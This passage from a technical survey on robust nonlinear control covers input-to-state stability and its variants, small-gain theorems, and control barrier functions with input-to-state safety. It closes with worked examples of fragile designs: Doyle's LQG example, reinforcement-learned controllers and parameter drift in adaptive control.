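With V = x²/2, the derivative is −x²(2 + x²) + x(1 + x²)d. Whenever |x| ≥ |d|, this is at most −x², and therefore

|x(t)| ≤ max{ e^(−t)|x(0)|, max|d| }.

The original loop had no global bound. Adding one term to the controller gives the loop a linear gain of 1, but requires more control effort. At x = 10, the original controller outputs −0.2 and the new one outputs −10.2, which a real actuator may be unable to deliver.

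Sontag proved in 1989 that such a redesign exists whenever the control enters the equation linearly, as it does here, and some smooth feedback stabilises the undisturbed system. The theorem covers only actuator errors. In 1996, Randy Freeman found a stabilisable system for which no continuous, time-invariant state feedback achieves ISS with respect to errors in measuring the state. There may therefore be no simple way to modify a controller that works well with exact measurements so that it tolerates a poor sensor.

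### Keeping usable constants

Sontag describes his approach as "topological" rather than "metric" because it concerns whether a gain exists, not how large it is. Anyone who needs a number has to derive it from the proof. In the plain ISS bound, the term γ(max|u|) also retains the largest disturbance forever, even if it ended long ago. ISS does imply that the state converges to zero when the disturbance fades, but the bound gives no rate.

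Grüne, in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, closes this gap with input-to-state dynamical stability (ISDS). Its bound is the larger of two quantities:

- μ(σ₀(|x(0)|), t), the fading effect of the start;
- the largest value of μ(γ(|u(τ)|), t − τ) over all past times τ.

Here σ₀ bounds the initial overshoot, and μ(r, t) is the level to which r has decayed after time t. Each past disturbance u(τ) counts as if it had put the state at γ(|u(τ)|) at time τ, after which its effect decays. Every ISS system is also ISDS, with any gain strictly larger than its ISS gain. The corresponding Lyapunov test requires dV/dt ≤ −g(V) whenever V exceeds γ(|u|), and it preserves the decay rate and the gains up to an arbitrarily small loss.

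For the cubic system, Grüne reserves a quarter of the decay and obtains the gain (4|u|/3)^(1/3), which is 10% above the true gain, |u|^(1/3). The bound decays as μ(r, t) = r/√(1 + r²t/2). Suppose a disturbance of 0.001 has lasted a long time and then stops. The bound starts at 0.11 and takes about 500 time units to halve, while the state takes 150 to fall from 0.1 to 0.05. This estimate is pessimistic, but the plain ISS bound would stay at 0.1 indefinitely.

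Reserving more of the decay to offset the input lowers the gain but slows convergence. For x' = −x + u, Grüne's formulas give a gain of 1/λ and a decay of e^(−(1−λ)t) for any λ between 0 and 1. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the gain from 2 to about 1.11 and the decay rate from 0.5 to 0.1. The sum form of ISS gives both a gain of 1 and a decay rate of 1 for this system, so part of the trade-off comes from bounding the state by the larger of the initial-state and input terms, even though their effects add.

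ISDS also yields an explicit stability margin, which is hard to extract from plain ISS. Grüne's *Input–to–state dynamical stability and its Lyapunov function characterization* shows that the inverse of the gain, γ⁻¹(|x|), is such a margin. For the cubic system it is 0.75|x|³, and an error of that size leaves at least a quarter of the original restoring force. But the margin is smallest near the origin, where the system is meant to operate. At x = 0.1, the tolerated error is only 0.00075.

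### Local, integral, incremental and stochastic versions

ISS demands a bound for every starting state and every bounded input. Few physical systems meet that, since every actuator has a limit. **Local ISS** asks for the same bound only when the start and the disturbance are below stated sizes. Dashkovskiy, Efimov and Sontag (2011), in *Input to State Stability and Allied System Properties*, use the example x' = −x + x² + u with |x(0)| < 1/2 and |u| < 1/4. In that range the x² term cancels at most half of the restoring force, so the long-run deviation is at most 2 max|u|. Constant disturbances show what happens at the edge:

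| Constant disturbance | Long-run deviation from x = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.26 | no bound |

Grüne notes that any asymptotically stable equilibrium has a local ISS bound for small enough additive disturbances. Calling a system "locally ISS" therefore adds little to calling it "stable" unless the author also states how large the initial state and the disturbance can be.

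**Integral ISS** suits disturbances that come in bursts. It limits the state by a fading term plus the accumulated disturbance, ∫γ(|u|)dt, in place of the peak. The system x' = −x + xu has this property. Its solution is x(0) e^(−t) exp(∫u dt), so an input of 2 that lasts three time units multiplies the state by about 20, and the state decays again once the burst ends. The Lyapunov test is the same except that α need only be positive away from zero. With V = ln(1 + x²),

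dV/dt ≤ −2x²/(1 + x²) + 2|u|.

The decay term never exceeds 2, however large the state, so a persistent input can outweigh it. The thermostat with a limited heating unit cannot offset a steady draught of 0.6, but it likewise recovers from any burst of finite total size.

Sontag applies integral ISS to a robot arm that swings and extends under a standard tracking controller. The arm reaches any constant target, but some bounded moving targets cause a resonance that makes its motion grow without limit, so it is not ISS. A proof based on the arm's mechanical energy shows that it is integral ISS. This gives a guarantee for targets that settle quickly enough, but no useful guarantee for a target that keeps moving forever.

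**Incremental ISS** compares two trajectories of the same system with different starts and inputs:

|x(t) − z(t)| ≤ max{ β(|x(0) − z(0)|, t), γ(max|u − v|) }.

It is the right property when there is no fixed equilibrium to return to, for example when a plant follows a changing reference or when an engineer wants to know how far a real system can drift from its simulation. Sontag's example is a receiver that must reproduce a chaotic signal sent through a noisy channel. The signal never settles, but the distance between the states of the transmitter and receiver stays within a bound set by the noise.

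Incremental ISS is stricter than ISS. The system x' = −x³ + ux is ISS, with a long-run deviation of at most √(max|u|), but it is not incrementally ISS. Under the constant input u = 1 it has stable states at both 1 and −1, so two trajectories that start at 0.01 and −0.01 end up 2 apart. The system x' = −x³ + u is incrementally ISS with a gain of (4|u − v|)^(1/3), so inputs that differ by 0.001 keep two trajectories within about 0.16 of each other in the long run. One can prove incremental ISS by finding a suitable Lyapunov function of the pair (x, z), where x and z are the states of two trajectories. For smooth systems, *Backstepping controller synthesis and characterizations of incremental stability* (2012) also gives a test based on contraction metrics, which measure whether neighbouring trajectories approach each other.

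**Stochastic versions** are necessary when the disturbance has no largest value, as with Gaussian noise. The term γ(max|u|) is then useless. These versions bound the average size of the state, or the state with a stated probability, in terms of the noise's variance. The Lyapunov test concerns the expected change of V. In the room, let w be independent from minute to minute with mean zero and standard deviation s. Taking V = x² gives

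E[x(k+1)²] = 0.81 E[x(k)²] + s²,

so the standard deviation of the temperature settles at 2.3s, far below the worst-case factor of 10. A bound of this type still allows rare large deviations. If the noise is Gaussian, the room spends about half an hour per year more than 9.2s from its setting. The result also depends on independence, so it does not cover a steady draught.

### Connecting components in series

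Large systems are easier to analyse in pieces, and ISS makes this possible. If a disturbance u drives a component with state x, and x in turn drives a component with state z, the whole chain is ISS whenever both components are. Sontag's proof adds their Lyapunov functions, after rescaling them so that the terms in x match:

dV₁/dt ≤ −α(|z|) + θ(|x|)

dV₂/dt ≤ −2θ(|x|) + σ(|u|).

When V₁ and V₂ are added, half of the decay in the second line cancels the +θ(|x|) in the first. The derivative of V₁ + V₂ is then at most −α(|z|) − θ(|x|) + σ(|u|), which gives an ISS-Lyapunov inequality for the chain. Stability without ISS would not be enough, because a decaying signal from one stable component can destabilise another.

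The gains compose, with the output of one becoming the input of the next. Linear gains of 2 and 3 give 6. With cube-root gains, small disturbances can grow much more. If x' = −x³ + u drives z' = −z³ + x, the long-run bound on |z| is |u|^(1/9), so a disturbance of 0.001 can push z to about 0.46. To keep z within 0.1, the disturbance must stay below a billionth. This chain is still ISS, which is another reason to ask for the gain itself.

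### Closing the loop with the small-gain condition

If each component drives the other, their bounds refer to each other. Suppose both start at zero and satisfy

|x₁| ≤ 0.5|x₂| + d and |x₂| ≤ 1.5|x₁|,

where |x₁| and |x₂| stand for peak values. Substituting the second bound into the first gives |x₁| ≤ 0.75|x₁| + d. Hence |x₁| ≤ 4d and |x₂| ≤ 6d.

This looks like circular reasoning, because each component is safe if the other behaves. Engineers who certify components separately write such conditional promises as assume-guarantee contracts, and *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) calls this the circularity problem. Neither A nor B follows from "A if B" and "B if A", as *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) also notes.

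The small-gain argument is valid because it uses more than the two conditional statements. Written out with care, it runs like this:

1. Pick any time T up to which the solution exists, and let X₁ and X₂ be the largest sizes of the two states up to T. Both are finite.
2. Neither component can react to the future, so the two bounds hold for X₁ and X₂ as well.
3. Therefore X₁ ≤ 0.75X₁ + d. Since X₁ is finite, we may subtract 0.75X₁ from both sides, which gives X₁ ≤ 4d.
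4. The number 4d does not depend on T. The state cannot blow up at any finite time, so the bound holds forever.

If the loop gain were 1.25, step 3 would give X₁ ≤ 1.25X₁ + d, which is true for every X₁ and so proves nothing. The argument also relies on the bounds holding for neighbours' signals of any size, which ISS provides. If the second component's bound holds only while |x₁| ≤ 1, the argument still works provided that 4d < 1. Because x₁ changes continuously, both bounds would apply until |x₁| first reached 1 and would keep it at or below 4d, so it never reaches 1. A contract of the form "if |x₁| ≤ 1 then |x₂| ≤ 1.5" has no gain to multiply, so other methods are needed to reconcile the components' contracts. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) tightens two components' contracts in turn until each one's assumption matches the other's guarantee.

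Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, proved the nonlinear version. For bounds that take the larger of their terms, the condition is

γ₁(γ₂(s)) < s for every s > 0,

so a signal of any size must come back smaller after one trip around the loop. Bounds that add their terms, like the pair above, need some slack in each gain, which the theorem represents with two extra functions. An earlier theorem by Mareels and Hill had treated inputs and outputs without making the role of the starting state explicit. Jiang and colleagues included it and gave a formula for the gain of the closed loop.

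Neither gain has to be linear. Grüne couples

x₁' = −x₁ + x₂³/2 and x₂' = −x₂³ + x₁.

His gains are γ₁(r) = 2r³/3 and γ₂(r) = (4r/3)^(1/3). The cube cancels the cube root, so γ₁(γ₂(r)) = 8r/9, which is less than r for every r > 0. The loop is therefore stable, and |x₁| never exceeds the larger of |x₁(0)| and 2|x₂(0)|³/3.

Sometimes the small-gain condition holds only for signals above a certain size. For example, when the cubic system x₁' = −x₁³ + x₂ has the weak feedback x₂ = 0.1x₁, a signal of size s returns as (0.1s)^(1/3), which is smaller than s only if s exceeds √0.1, or about 0.32. The closed loop, x₁' = −x₁³ + 0.1x₁, settles at 0.32 or −0.32 even with no outside disturbance. Jiang and colleagues cover this case with practical ISS, which adds a constant to the bound. Reducing the feedback to 0.001x₁ lowers the threshold to about 0.03, but any positive feedback leaves one, because the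 ratio of a cube root to its input grows without limit near zero. A component with a linear gain would still return to zero under the same weak feedback.

Like the linear version, the condition does not depend on signs, so a stable loop can fail it. The loop x₁' = −x₁ − 2x₂, x₂' = −x₂ + 2x₁ has a loop gain of 4 but is stable because the feedback opposes the deviation. An engineer whose loop fails the condition should look for a Lyapunov function of the whole loop before concluding that it is unstable.

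Checking each loop separately is not enough when a system has many components. Suppose that each of three components satisfies |xᵢ| ≤ 0.6(|xⱼ| + |xₖ|) + d. Two neighbours of size 1 together push the third to 1.2, and the system xᵢ' = −xᵢ + 0.6(xⱼ + xₖ) + d diverges, even though the gain is only 0.36 around any pair and 0.22 around all three. For linear gains whose effects add, the right test is whether the matrix of gains Γ has a spectral radius below 1. The spectral radius is 1.2 in this example and 0.87 for the pair with gains 0.5 and 1.5.

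If a network passes, each component can have a size limit cᵢ such that its neighbours, at their own limits, cannot push it up to its limit, which means Γc < c. For the pair, c = (1, 1.73) works, since Γc = (0.87, 1.5). *Scalable Practical Synchronization of Heterogeneous Linear Systems* (2026) uses such a vector for networks of linear systems. Dashkovskiy and colleagues give the nonlinear version and show how to build a Lyapunov function for the whole network from those of its components.

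The number of possible gains grows with the square of the number of components, so larger networks need software. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) trains a neural Lyapunov function for each component together with the matrix of gains. A formal verifier then searches for states that violate the inequalities, and training resumes with any it finds. The result counts as a proof only once the verifier has shown that no violations remain.

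## Bounding how far a safety limit can be breached

ISS bounds how far a disturbance can push a system from its equilibrium. Safety requirements usually set limits that a system must not cross but may move freely within. For example, a truck must not come too close to the car in front, and a robot must not cross the edge of its workspace. Stability doesn't guarantee that a system stays within these limits, because a stable system can swing past a limit on its way back to equilibrium.

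### Forward invariance and barrier functions

A set of states is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. A system that obeys a safety limit now may be unable to keep obeying it. For example, a car moving at 20 m/s towards a wall 10 m away would have to brake at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, to stop in time. The designer therefore has to find a smaller set of states from which the controller can always respect the limit.

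A barrier function h describes such a set. It is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside, so h ≥ 0 means safe. Early versions of the method required h' ≥ 0 everywhere, which forbids any movement towards the boundary. Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, show how strict this is with the system x' = −x and the limit x ≥ 0. The state always moves towards zero and never crosses it, yet no barrier function satisfies the early condition. The usual condition today is

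h' ≥ −a h, with a > 0,

which implies h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−at). The system may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

A safety filter applies this condition to an existing controller. At each moment, it replaces the proposed command with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality. If the proposed command already satisfies it, the filter does not change it.

For example, a small robot must not cross a line on the floor. It can set its velocity directly, and h is its distance from the line in metres. With a = 2 per second, the filter limits its approach speed to 1 m/s at half a metre from the line, 0.2 m/s at 10 cm, and zero at the line.

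### How far a disturbance can push the state

Now suppose the wheels slip, so that the robot's velocity differs from the command by d. The filter then achieves only

h' ≥ −a h − c|d|,

where c is the strength with which the disturbance acts on h. For the robot, c = 1. Let D be the largest value of |d|, and define η = h + cD/a. Since cD/a is constant,

η' = h' ≥ −a h − cD = −a η.

So η(t) ≥ η(0) e^(−at), and in terms of h,

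h(t) ≥ e^(−at) h(0) − (1 − e^(−at)) cD/a.

If the system starts safe, the first term is never negative, so h ≥ −cD/a at all times. With a = 2 per second, c = 1 and a slip of at most 0.1 m/s, the robot crosses the line by at most 0.05 m. A steady slip of 0.1 m/s can produce exactly this breach, because when the robot is 0.05 m past the line, the filter commands a retreat at 0.1 m/s, which cancels the slip.

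The formula also covers a robot that starts on the wrong side of the line. If someone pushes it half a metre over, it is at most 11 cm over one second later, even with the slip.

A larger a gives a smaller breach, but it lets the robot brake later and harder. With a = 10, the bound falls to 1 cm. A robot travelling at 1 m/s then starts to brake only 10 cm before the line, and it would cover that distance during a measurement delay of 0.1 seconds.

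### Input-to-state safety

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, proved the general version for disturbances that add to the control input. Suppose that, in a region around the safe set and for every disturbance up to a stated size,

h' ≥ −α(h) − ι(|d|),

where α and ι are increasing functions that are zero at zero. Then the larger set h ≥ −γ(max|d|) is forward invariant, with γ(r) = −α⁻¹(−ι(r)). On the edge of this set the two terms on the right cancel, so h cannot fall any further. A safe set with this property is called input-to-state safe. The theorem is local by choice, since a bound for very large disturbances would only confirm that the state can go far into the unsafe region.

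Ordinary safety does not imply input-to-state safety. Kolathaya and Ames use the system x' = −x + x²u with the limit x ≤ 2. It is safe with u = 0, but a constant disturbance of 1 drives x from the limit to infinity in 0.69 time units. Adding the feedback u = −x² gives the bound h ≥ −D²/4, where h = 2 − x and D is the maximum disturbance size. This bound is cautious, because the feedback at x = 2 prevents any breach until the disturbance exceeds 4.5, and at that size the formula allows a breach of about 5.

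The same repair works generally. Let G be the rate at which the input changes h. Adding G/ε to the command raises h' by G²/ε, while the disturbance lowers it by at most G|d|. Completing the square shows that together they lower h' by at most εd²/4, so the breach is at most εD²/(4a). A smaller ε gives a tighter bound, but the extra term acts all the time. With ε = 10, it adds 0.1 m/s of retreat to the robot's command, so the robot stops 5 cm short of the line even without a disturbance.

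To lessen this drawback, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021) let ε increase with h in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*. The filter then reacts strongly near the limit and weakly when far from it.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) showed why a barrier condition can pull the state back toward the safe set. Outside that set, −h is positive. If the condition also holds in an open region there, −h decreases, so it serves as a Lyapunov function for the distance from safety. The safe set then attracts nearby states, provided that it is bounded or that solutions exist for all time. It still attracts them under disturbances that fade quickly enough as the state approaches the boundary. Under other disturbances, up to some size, a slightly larger set attracts the state. A filter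 whose condition holds only inside the safe set does not guarantee recovery after a breach. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) makes this recovery an explicit design requirement for linear systems.

Lyu and colleagues proved the converse of the safety theorem, that every input-to-state safe system has a barrier function of this kind. Requiring one therefore rules out no input-to-state safe system, although the proof doesn't make one easy to find. Lyu and colleagues also showed how to convert a bound on h into a distance, since h may not be measured in units of distance. If y is the distance inside the limit in metres and h = y³, a bound of h ≥ −0.001 allows a breach of 10 cm.

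Input-to-state safety covers errors that add to the command, but a weak actuator scales the command down. Lyu and colleagues found that the gain errors a standard filter tolerates depend on whether the plant and the original controller push towards the limit or away from it. Their modified filter tolerates any gain of at least half the nominal value, but uses more control effort.

### Buffers, bounded breaches and penalties

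A designer can use the bound to set a buffer. If the filter's boundary is 5 cm inside the true limit, the robot stays within the true limit for every slip up to 0.1 m/s. Control engineers call this constraint tightening. The table compares this filter with one that uses the true limit, for a robot that can retreat at no more than 0.2 m/s.

| Largest slip (m/s) | Worst breach without a buffer | Worst breach with a 5 cm buffer |
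|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.10 | 5 cm | none |
| 0.15 | 7.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 0.20 | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| 0.25 | no bound | no bound |

Beyond the stated slip, the breach grows gradually from zero until the motors reach their limit. The buffer takes up 5 cm of floor space at all times, even when there is no slip. In a corridor with 8 cm to spare, a buffer on each side would leave no position the robot is allowed to occupy.

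Another way to tighten the constraint is to add the worst effect of the disturbance to the barrier condition, as *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) does for linear systems. This limits the robot's approach speed to 2h − 0.1, so the robot again stops 5 cm before the line. Controllers that plan ahead must also allow for errors that build up along the plan. A slip of 0.1 m/s accumulates to a 1 m error over ten seconds if the planner ignores future corrections, but to only 5 cm if it includes feedback with a = 2.

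Accepting a bounded breach avoids this loss of space. It makes sense when a small breach does little harm, as with a motor that runs slightly above its recommended temperature. But any disturbance, however small, may cause some breach. If the disturbance is larger than expected, the breach grows according to the same formula, up to the point where the actuators can no longer respond.

Soft constraints instead let an optimiser break a limit, with a penalty for doing so. They are useful when a disturbance has pushed the state somewhere from which no plan can meet the limit, because the optimiser can still find the least bad plan, whereas a hard constraint would leave it with no solution.

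How far the optimiser can breach a safety limit depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose a task goes best with a tool at position p = 3 cm, but the limit is 2 cm, and the optimiser minimises (p − 3)² plus a penalty for exceeding the limit.

- If the penalty is λ times the breach, λ = 1 gives p = 2.5, and every λ of at least 2 gives exactly p = 2.
- If the penalty is λ times the square of the breach, the breach is 1/(1 + λ), which is never zero.

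Schoellig and colleagues note that a large enough linear penalty is exact in convex problems, so the optimiser breaks the limit only when no solution can satisfy it. Designers often add a quadratic term to discourage large breaches.

Bounding the breach under a disturbance takes a separate proof, because a penalty alone does not guarantee a bound. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) combines softening constraints by priority with a safe set that is invariant under disturbances. Reinforcement learning often uses a weaker formulation that limits only the expected total cost of breaches. If that cost is proportional to the size of the breach, a limit of 1 cm per run on average permits a breach of 1 m in one run out of a hundred.

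### Tests on an automated truck

In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a heavy truck without a trailer. The truck followed a recorded vehicle that travelled at 16 m/s and then braked hard. They defined h as the following distance minus a safe distance that depends on both vehicles' speeds. An ordinary safety filter kept h positive in simulation but repeatedly failed on the real truck, because the engine and brakes responded late. The actual acceleration differed from the commanded acceleration by up to about 4 m/s², so they designed for an error of 4.5 m/s².

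They used ε = ε₀ e^(λh) and tried nine pairs of values for ε₀ and λ, with three runs for each pair. The table shows five of the pairs. The last column is the extra following distance before the vehicle in front braked.

| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed minimum h (m) | Lowest measured h (m) | Extra distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
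| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 | 0.35 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 | −1.3 | 2.2 |

Making ε depend on h greatly improved the guarantee. The second and third settings performed almost identically on the road, but one guarantees a breach of at most 7 m and the other at most 202.5 m, which is too large to be useful. But the setting with the tightest guarantee had the worst breach of the five, because a large λ strengthens the reaction after a breach and weakens it beforehand.

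There are two reasons to treat the guarantees with caution. First, the lag depends on the commands, which makes it a model error. Alan and colleagues measured it with the original filter, but the robust filter sends different commands, so the error may be larger. Second, the theorem assumes that the truck can brake as hard as necessary. With ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, if both vehicles are travelling at 16 m/s and h has fallen to its guaranteed minimum, the formula gives a braking command of about 18 m/s². No truck can brake that hard, and the shortfall would exceed the 4.5 m/s² that the guarantee covers.

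*Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (Li, Chen and Dimarogonas, 2026) addresses the second problem by deriving the smallest ε for which some command within the actuator's limits satisfies the safety condition. This minimum also limits how tightly the method can bound a breach. In a simulated car that could brake at up to 6 m/s², the paper's filter stayed within the actuator's limits, while an earlier hand-tuned filter exceeded them.

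The simulation doesn't prove that the condition holds for every safe state. The proof needs an upper bound on how fast h changes with the state, but the value used, 0.2, is too low, because h changes by 1 for every metre of following distance. The proof also requires every state to be within 0.1 of a sample point, and 2,000 points are far too few for that in a range of 60 m by 20 m/s by 20 m/s.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots…*, apply the approach to a real humanoid robot. Their filter adjusts the planned joint velocities, and a second controller computes the torques. They treat the tracking error, the difference between planned and actual motion, as the disturbance, and the guarantee again depends on a bound on this error. The filter enforced several limits at once while the robot walked, followed an operator's movements and balanced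 on one leg.

### When any breach is too much

For some limits, a small breach is as bad as a large one. A robot falls off a loading dock whether its wheel goes 1 cm or 10 cm over the edge. The breach shrinks to zero with the disturbance, but the harm stays the same. For such limits, a bound on the breach is useful only for choosing a buffer. Kolathaya and Ames point out that engineers had no way to estimate how large buffers should be, though they already used them because small sensing errors made cars cross lane boundaries and delays made drones collide.

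The buffer has to be at least cD/a, so a 10 cm buffer protects the robot only from slips of up to 0.2 m/s. Most of the remaining work is finding a trustworthy upper bound D on the disturbance. Gaussian noise has no such bound, so the designer then has to accept some probability of failure.

Collision limits can also interfere with each other, since a robot that avoids its neighbour may move towards a wall. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* analyses robots that push away from anything closer than a set margin larger than the true minimum distance. The theorem applies the small-gain condition only to breaches, so robots that are far apart don't have to satisfy it. Such controllers had worked in experiments without a proof, but they fail in some scenarios.

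The truck has both kinds of limit. Following a little too closely is a minor fault, but touching the vehicle in front is serious. When both vehicles have stopped, the safe distance is 2 m, so h has to stay above −2 to rule out contact. None of the guarantees in the table ensures this, although the lowest measured value of h was −1.3. With ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the guarantee would rule out contact if the acceleration error were at most 1.9 m/s² instead of 4.5. A better model of the brakes might reduce the error that far without increasing the following distance.

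## Detecting designs that work nominally but tolerate almost no error

A controller can be stable, and even optimal, for its nominal model and still fail under an error too small to measure. Control theorists have found such designs in optimal, adaptive and predictive control. In each case the stability proof was correct but guaranteed no useful margin.

### Optimal control from noisy measurements

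A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller minimises the average of squared deviations and squared control effort in a linear system with Gaussian noise. Its Kalman filter estimates the state from the measurements, and its feedback law multiplies the estimate by fixed gains. If the controller can measure the whole state exactly, the feedback law alone has good guaranteed margins. In 1978 John Doyle showed that the combination of filter and feedback law has no guaranteed margins.

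Tu (2017) works through Doyle's example, an unstable plant with two states:

x₁' = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂' = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v.

Here m is the actual actuator gain divided by the nominal one, so the design assumes m = 1. The process noise w has intensity σ, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

The optimal feedback is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4+q). The filter corrects each estimate by d times the gap between the measured and predicted y, with d = 2 + √(4+σ). The plant responds to the control as m/(s−1)². Eliminating the estimates gives the controller's transfer function, df(2s−1)/(s² + (d+f−2)s + df + 1), so the closed-loop poles are the roots of

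(s−1)² (s² + (d+f−2)s + df + 1) + m df (2s−1).

If all the roots have negative real parts, every coefficient of this polynomial must be positive. Only the last two coefficients depend on m, and they give the conditions

1 + (1−m)df > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m−1)df > 0.

For q = σ = 60, both d and f are 10, so the first condition requires m < 1.01 and the second requires m > 0.92. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the full Routh-Hurwitz test raises the lower limit to 0.93.

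With both states measured, the same feedback law gives the polynomial s² + (mf − 2)s + 1, which is stable for every m above 2/f.

| q and σ | d and f | Stable gain factors, LQG | Stable gain factors, both states measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 4 | 0.92 to 1.06 | above 0.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.93 to 1.01 | above 0.2 |
| 9,600 | 100 | 0.990 to 1.0001 | above 0.02 |

No choice of q and σ lets this design tolerate a gain increase of more than 6.25%. Larger values reduce this tolerance, although a designer might raise σ to make the controller more cautious about disturbances.

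The weakness is at low frequencies. Very slow process noise hardly moves the measurement, and a very slow control signal hardly moves the sum x₁ + x₂ that the cost penalises, so good feedback there lowers the cost very little. The loop response at zero frequency is −df/(df+1), or −0.990 when d = f = 10, and a 1% gain increase moves it to the critical point −1. The problem is visible in the nominal model alone, because the complementary sensitivity at zero frequency is −100. A constant sensor offset of 0.01 therefore shifts x₁ by 1.

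In 1979 Doyle and Gunter Stein published a fix, later called loop transfer recovery. The designer gives the filter a false noise model, in which a strong disturbance enters together with the control. For q = 60 and a fictitious intensity of one million, the stable range in Doyle's example widens to between 0.27 and 3.1. However, the design becomes more sensitive to sensor noise, because the two filter gains rise from 10 each to about 47 and 1,046. The method can also fail for plants that first move in the wrong direction when pushed.

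### Reinforcement learning finds the same fragile controller

Reinforcement learning searches for a controller that maximises a reward, often without using a model of the plant. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether searching without a model avoids the weakness that comes from relying on one. They used Doyle's plant, sampled every 0.1 seconds, with q and σ both equal to 1,000, and optimised a controller with four free parameters by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points.

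| Controller | Cost | Stable gain factors | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Learned | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.33° |

The learned controller was slightly less fragile, but only because the search stopped short of the optimum. With enough data, it would converge to the LQG controller. To save time, Venkataraman and Seiler computed the expected reward and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from simulations, so the fragility comes from the objective, and more training data would not remove it.

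Adding process noise during training reduced the margins further. Noise enters the loop from outside, so training with it doesn't expose the learner to a loop that responds differently from the nominal one. Multiplying the control signal in each training run by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b was effective. As b rose from 0 to 0.4, the disk margin increased, but so did the value of the cost function.

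Venkataraman and Seiler repeated the experiment on a simplified flexible aircraft, using a controller too simple to reproduce the LQG solution. Without perturbations, the 25 trials had similar costs, between 0.0075 and 0.0085, but their symmetric disk margins guaranteed stability for gain increases of only 1.3% in the worst trial and 31% in the best. Two controllers with almost the same cost can therefore differ greatly in robustness. Random input gains again improved the margins. Venkataraman and Seiler left a theoretical explanation to later work, so anyone who uses the method still has to compute the margin after training.

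### Adaptive control and parameter drift

An adaptive controller, an early kind of learning controller, adjusts its own parameters while it runs. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several such controllers were stable for plants with unknown coefficients. The proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the number of the plant's poles and exactly how many more poles than zeros it had. Real plants always have extra dynamics at high frequencies, so the designer knows neither number.

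*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed what happens when these assumptions fail. The nominal plant is 2/(s+1). The real plant has an additional factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which adds a fast, well-damped pair of poles. The controller is u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is the reference and y is the measured output. Each gain changes at a rate proportional to the product of the tracking error and the signal that the gain multiplies.

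The simplest case has a reference of zero and a constant disturbance D at the output. The measured output and the tracking error e are then the same signal, so

dk_y/dt = −e².

The right-hand side is never positive, and k_y falls as long as any error remains. A constant disturbance always leaves some error, so k_y keeps falling. This is harmless in the nominal model, because the loop is stable for every negative k_y. With the two extra poles, the loop becomes unstable once k_y falls below −17.

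If the loop settles quickly compared with the drift, then e = D/(1 − 2k_y), and k_y reaches −17 after roughly 7,200/D² seconds. That is about 13 minutes for a disturbance of 3 and 22 hours for a disturbance of 0.3. A smaller disturbance delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. Rohrs and colleagues likewise found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. Their simulations included these cases:

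| Reference | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | settles |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output appears to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | output appears to settle, then unstable |

The frequency 16.1 rad/s matters because the plant lags by 180° there. The adaptation acts like a gain that grows with time at the frequency of the error, and with that lag the loop feeds the growing signal back in phase. The last two rows are more worrying in practice because Rohrs and colleagues found the same drift at every disturbance frequency they tried. To an engineer watching only the output, the loop would seem to work normally until shortly before it failed.

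These results started a long dispute. In an earlier version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence, because instability could result "with high probability". The 1985 paper limits the claim to the algorithms as published, applied to plants with unmodelled dynamics.

Karl Johan Åström replied in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, arguing that the real problem was a lack of information. A constant reference can determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two, so the pair can drift along a curve of values that fit equally well until it reaches a bad one. A large enough low-frequency sinusoidal reference determines both parameters and stops the drift. If the reference cannot be chosen, the controller can add a test signal or stop adapting, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

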